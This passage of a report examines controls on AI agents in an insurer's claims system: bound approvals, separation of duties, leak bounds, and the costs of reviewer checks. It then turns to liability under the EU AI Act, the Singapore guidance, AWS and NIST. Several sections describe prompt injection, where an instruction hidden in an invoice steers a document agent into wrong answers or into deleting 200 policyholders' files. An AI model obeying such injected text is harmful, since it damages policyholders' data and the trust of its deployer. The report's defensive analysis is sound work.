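The insurer can require approval for each payment or similar action. The approval should cover the exact action, so that nobody can change the action afterwards. L3M does this for build files, which contain commands for turning source code into a program. A person approves a fingerprint of the file, and any edit cancels the approval. The insurer could tie each payment approval to the amount, the bank account and the claim number. If an agent changed the account after the claims handler had approved the payment, the payment would fail.

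The software also has to wait for the approval before it acts. Wang distinguishes systems that can pause an action before it takes effect from those that only receive evidence afterwards. If the payment firm's agent pays first and reports later, an "approval" in the insurer's records couldn't have prevented the payment.

### Splitting a task between agents

Separation of duties is an old rule in accounting and security that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. Eisenach and colleagues apply it to agents. One party proposes an action and another authorises it, and an agent that reads private data can't also send data to the outside world.

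They also describe a way to handle untrusted documents. Suppose a separate agent with no access to the mailbox, archive or payment system reads a repairer's invoice. Ordinary software prompts it to say whether the work matches the claim, accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". An instruction hidden in the invoice could make this agent answer wrongly, but the text of the instruction would never reach the coordinator. Each answer gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, provided nothing else about the reply, such as its timing, carries information.

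The insurer would also need the amount on the invoice, but software could reject anything other than a number below the claim's limit.

The same idea can limit leaks. In another example, one agent can read a private project but has no network access, and a second agent can search the web but can't read the project. They communicate only through messages with a total length of *k* bytes. Let *S* be the private project, *M* the messages, *E* everything the second agent sends out and *Z* the information that is already public. Then:

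I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, and *H* measures how much information the messages can contain. The second agent can't reveal more about the project than it received, and *k* bytes can carry at most 8*k* bits, so 200 bytes can leak at most 1,600 bits, however many websites the agent visits. This holds only if messages have a fixed length and there is no other route between the agents, and L3M doesn't yet enforce that limit.

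1,600 bits would be a tiny part of the insurer's archive. But a 40-character API key takes up only 320 bits, so the first agent could still leak the key if it could read it.

### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured the drawbacks of restrictions using 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They ran each task three times with the same model, Claude Opus 5, and used a second, cheaper model as the reviewer. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with its permission checks turned off.

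| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 59.5% | 53 |
| L3M with free use of commands | 41.7% | 53 |
| L3M with a reviewer for commands | 40.5% or 43.2% | 101 or 107 |
| L3M without commands | 27.0% | 53 |

In the last setup, the agent could take only actions that the system could undo or whose effects were limited in advance. It solved about two-thirds as many tasks as L3M did with unrestricted use of commands. The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret because the researchers hadn't tuned L3M for performance.

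Review had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent solved. The two figures in that row differ in whether the system rejected or allowed a command when the agent and reviewer couldn't agree. Overall, review increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and tokens by about 50%, and delayed each reviewed command by a median of 8.6 seconds. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. If this held for the insurer, a claims handler would see about one reviewed action in 40, which might make them less likely to click "allow" without reading.

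But the tasks didn't include attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmful commands the reviewer would catch. The reviewer relies partly on the agent's explanation, which could omit that a bank account number came from a suspicious email. The case for L3M's security rests instead on mathematical proofs about individual checks in its code. Eisenach and colleagues argue that these checks work together to protect the whole system but haven't proved it.

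Of the parties the insurer relies on, the payment firm still has the most power, because it holds the bank key and also runs the agent that uses it. A broker inside the payment firm wouldn't change that. The insurer could instead ask its bank to also require the insurer's approval for payments above a certain amount, as many banks allow for business accounts. The payment firm could then prepare a large payment but couldn't release it until someone at the insurer had checked and approved it.

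## Who is responsible under law and official guidance?

The insurer can ask its bank to require a second approval for large payments, but the bank may refuse. Much of each party's control depends on what companies choose to offer and what their customers can negotiate. Law can change that because, unlike a contract, it binds companies that haven't agreed to it. Official guidance isn't binding by itself, but a law or contract can make it compulsory.

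### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives most of its duties to companies in three roles:

- The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a model that can serve many purposes, such as the language model behind an agent.
- The provider of an AI system develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name.
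- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work.

In the insurer's system, the software vendor is the provider of the document agent and the insurer is its deployer. The insurer is both provider and deployer of the coordinator, because its own developers built it. The payment firm built the payment agent and runs it, so it probably has both roles too. The Act has no separate category for the runtime provider or the archive, so it can apply to them only as suppliers to someone else's system.

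A deployer can also become a provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The insurer bought its document agent for storm claims. If it used the agent to set health insurance prices, it would take on the provider's duties for that use.

### Which agents are high-risk

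Most AI agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in eight listed areas. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people's credit.

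The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the settlement of storm-damage claims. The insurer's agents are therefore probably not high-risk, however much money they can pay out. The category depends on a system's purpose, not its credentials, so an agent that sorts job applications may be high-risk even if it has only a read-only token.

### What applies in December 2026

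In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left other duties in place, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025; December 2, 2026 for a new ban on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
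| Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025; weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models and inform the companies that build on them | Model providers | August 2, 2025 |
| Meet transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated content | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market |
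| Meet the rules for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas | System providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | System providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

None of the duties already in force sets out how a deployer must store, limit or revoke an agent's credentials. However, EU data protection law applies to the personal data that agents handle, and insurers must also follow financial services law.

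Companies will have even longer to prepare if their high-risk system is already in use when the new rules start, because the rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The amendments also include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The entry describes a type of technology and doesn't classify agents as high-risk.

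### Logs "under their control"

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require those systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

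Suppose the insurer did use its agents to price health insurance. It can read and delete the session transcripts on the hosted runtime, so it probably controls them and would have to keep them for six months. It doesn't control the archive's log, and the archive isn't part of the AI system. The runtime's proxy may keep a log of when it attached the archive key. If customers can't get that log, perhaps neither the insurer nor the software vendor controls it, in which case neither would have to keep it.

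Article 26 doesn't define control, so a regulator or court could read the term more broadly. On the narrow reading, a deployer that chooses a runtime with poor access to logs has to keep fewer of them, which is an odd result for a rule meant to help investigators.

The deployer has other duties that don't depend on controlling logs. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But it may struggle to notice a misused credential when the best evidence is in another company's log.

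### Information owed along the supply chain

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For an agent's credentials, it could cover which scopes the supplier offers, how fast it revokes a stolen key and which logs it will hand over. The article doesn't mention any of these, so the companies have to work them out themselves. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

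Under the July amendments, breaches of this rule can now lead to fines. The amendments also spelled out that the original provider must give a company that takes over its role adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

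The rule for suppliers has two large gaps. It protects only the system's provider, so an insurer that merely deploys an agent it bought can't use the rule to demand information from the runtime provider. It also exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A developer who publishes an open-source skill that prints tokens into the model's context would not have to give the provider any information under this article.

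*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a further problem with multi-agent systems. An agent may choose an outside web service while it is running, and the service's provider may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system. It is hard to sign an agreement with that provider if nobody knew the agent would use its service. Schnurr considers it an open question whether the rule exempts such services, since many are free to use but few are open-source.

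Schnurr worries that suppliers will refuse to serve high-risk systems if the duties are vague or excessive. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties for suppliers. The concern is still reasonable, because an archive with thousands of customers might rather lose one insurer as a customer than negotiate special terms. Gardhouse and colleagues see the opposite danger, arguing that rules based on what providers disclose don't solve the problem of responsibility scattered among many companies.

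### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* deals with credentials much more directly. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles and divides the work on most of them among several parties.

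One principle is traceable identity, which means being able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. The contributors want agents to have credentials with a limited scope and lifetime, which the agents can't transfer to others. They divide the work as follows:

| Party | Identity and credential work | In the insurer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin and capabilities; signal major changes | Model provider |
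| Agent developer | Build the systems that issue credentials; let agents prove who authorised them and for what | Software vendor, payment firm and the insurer's own developers |
| Deployer | Set identity policies; manage credentials throughout their life; recheck agents when they or their models change | Insurer; payment firm for its own agent |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted runtime, so that they don't work elsewhere | Runtime provider |

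An agent may keep working after the session in which a user authorised it has ended, so the parties also share the job of setting a policy on whether its credentials expire, pass to someone else or need new approval. The insurer would need such a policy if a claims handler resigned while the coordinator was still using her mailbox token.

Logging also crosses company boundaries. The contributors assign responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent to the operator of the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents. For the insurer's claims, that operator could be the insurer, which wrote the coordinator, or the runtime provider, which runs it.

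The division of responsibilities has no entry for resource services, so the insurer could be responsible for managing the archive's key. The archive sells only one version of this key and takes days to cancel it. The contributors describe their findings on agents as exploratory, and nobody is required to follow them.

### AWS's line and Singapore's line

Cloud companies have long had their own rules for dividing security work with their customers. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes AWS's shared responsibility model, in which AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its services (security "of" the cloud) and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The customer's share depends on which service it uses, how sensitive its data is and which laws apply to it. Outside auditors regularly test the security that AWS is responsible for.

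This model has only two parties, so if the insurer ran the vendor's document agent on AWS, all the work that the Singapore Consensus splits between agent developer and deployer would count as the customer's responsibility. The insurer and the vendor would have to divide that work in their own contract.

Responsibility can also be hard to divide when the cloud company makes choices on the customer's behalf. The AWS toolkit that Unit 42 studied, for example, created overly broad roles in customers' accounts. A customer that relied on it might reasonably say that AWS had helped create the risk.

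Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. The framework recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs, and giving it an identity so that an organisation can track it and establish who is accountable for it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, reads the framework as keeping the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for it.

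The approaches can assign responsibility for the same failure differently. Suppose a bug in the vendor's code makes the document agent open the wrong customer's file. AWS's model puts the problem on the AWS customer's side, because the infrastructure worked. The Singapore Consensus points to the agent developer, which should have limited the agent's permissions to its task. On Wang's reading of the Singapore framework, the insurer remains accountable even if the vendor has to fix the bug.

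### NIST's unfinished project

The United States is still working out its technical guidance on agent identity. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked the public how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how systems should handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how they should tie a person's approval to the agent that uses it. NIST also asked whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the aggregation problem that Tallam considers unsolved.

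NIST asked how organisations can make logs of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof and verifiable. It also asked how to trace an action back to the human authorisation for it, so that nobody can later deny responsibility.

NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products to test answers, and to publish a practice guide. One standard it is considering, SCIM, could help organisations create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. The first project would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The project could help the insurer manage its coordinator, but not a policyholder's personal AI agent that submits a claim.

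The comment period ended on April 2, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The listing for a November 10 talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still describes the project as "planned". The guide would be advice and wouldn't bind private companies by itself.

### Who should have the final say?

These laws and guides assign tasks, but they don't settle who should decide when the parties disagree about what an agent may do. There are serious arguments for giving that decision to the provider, to the deployer, or to whoever can best prevent the harm.

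Wang describes the case for the companies that develop the most capable models. They know the most about how their models work and fail, and they can see dangerous abilities before customers do. If a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, someone has to act before the model spreads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that developers should have to submit such models to testing and auditing, and that release should stop if a model doesn't meet safety standards. This is a strong argument about releasing models, but Amodei's proposals, as Wang reports them, don't address who should approve an insurer's payment.

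Resource services have a different case for control, which *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calls "platform control". Agents can overload a service, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. The service's operator has to protect all its users, so it wants the right to refuse an agent even when an account holder has authorised that agent.

Wang himself thinks the deployer should have the final say. In his view, whether an action is acceptable depends on facts that a model developer rarely has, such as the customer's contract, local regulations and the company's approval rules. The deployer knows these facts and also has to answer for the result. A model developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence". Wang wants developers to limit what their models can do and deployers to decide which actions go ahead.

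Wang compares the two positions using six criteria, including knowledge of the context, responsibility for the consequences and early awareness of a model's dangers. Only the last of these clearly favours the model developer. Two other criteria, working across different runtimes and leaving lasting evidence, closely match the strengths of the action certificates he designed. His argument also assumes that the deployer bears the consequences, but a policyholder whose files leak bears some of them too.

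Zhang and Xu explain why neither side should have unlimited control. They model a user, an agent provider and a platform, which each invest before bargaining over the gains. As an invented example, suppose an insurer and its vendor could spend €100,000 adapting an agent to a bank's website, which would save €150,000 of work. If the bank could then demand half the savings by threatening to block the agent, the insurer and vendor would lose €25,000 overall. Expecting this, they wouldn't build the agent.

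Giving account holders an unlimited right to use agents causes the opposite problem. Suppose the vendor could spend €20,000 on safeguards that would prevent €50,000 of expected losses, but it would bear only €10,000 of those losses itself. The vendor would save money by leaving the safeguards out, and the bank and its other customers would bear most of the harm.

They propose "certified delegation", under which a platform couldn't refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent had the user's authorisation and met standards for security, logging and revocation. The platform could still block agents that didn't meet these conditions. Their simulations support this arrangement, but the parameters are illustrative and don't come from real disputes. The proposal also needs a certifier that both platforms and users trust.

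*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) takes the third position, that responsibility should follow the ability to prevent harm. It starts from the idea that a company can fairly be held responsible for a risk only if it knows about the risk and can control it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but not where the models are weak. Reed and colleagues would therefore consider what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The regulated company that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, though this rule could also add to Microsoft's duties as a supplier.

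### One deletion under three rules

Suppose a hidden instruction in a repairer's invoice gets the document agent to delete 200 policyholders' files. The archive offers only full-access keys. The runtime's proxy attaches the key because the request is going to an approved address, and the archive deletes the files immediately.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems wouldn't decide this case, because they won't yet apply in December 2026 and probably don't cover storm claims. The insurer's contracts, data protection law and general liability law would largely determine who pays. The three positions suggest what those contracts and future laws should aim for.

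| Rule | Who should have stopped the deletion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer decides | The insurer, by requiring a person to approve every deletion | It would need its own gateway to enforce this, and a copied key would bypass the gateway |
| Provider decides | The model provider, by holding back a model that obeys hidden instructions; or the archive, by refusing deletions by agents | The model provider can't tell a wrongful deletion from routine removal of old files; the archive might block useful work |
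| Best-placed party acts | The archive, by selling read-only keys or delaying deletions; the insurer remains primarily responsible | Someone has to work out what each company knew and could have done |

Certified delegation wouldn't necessarily have prevented the deletion. Zhang and Xu limit an agent to what the account holder may do, and the insurer was allowed to delete its own files. To prevent it, the certificate would also have had to limit the agent to its task, which was to read one invoice.

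Suppose instead that the archive had sold read-only keys, but the insurer bought a full-access key to save time. If the deployer has the final say, the insurer is still responsible. If the provider has the final say, the model provider or the archive still had the power to intervene. But if responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm, most of the archive's share moves to the insurer, which could have avoided the deletion by buying a read-only key.

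That makes the third rule fairer to the companies but slower for the people they harm. A policyholder who has lost her files knows she dealt with the insurer, but she can't know which keys the archive sold or what the runtime's proxy could check, and the companies may disagree about both. If the insurer stayed primarily responsible, as Reed and colleagues propose, she could claim against the insurer first and leave it to recover the archive's share.
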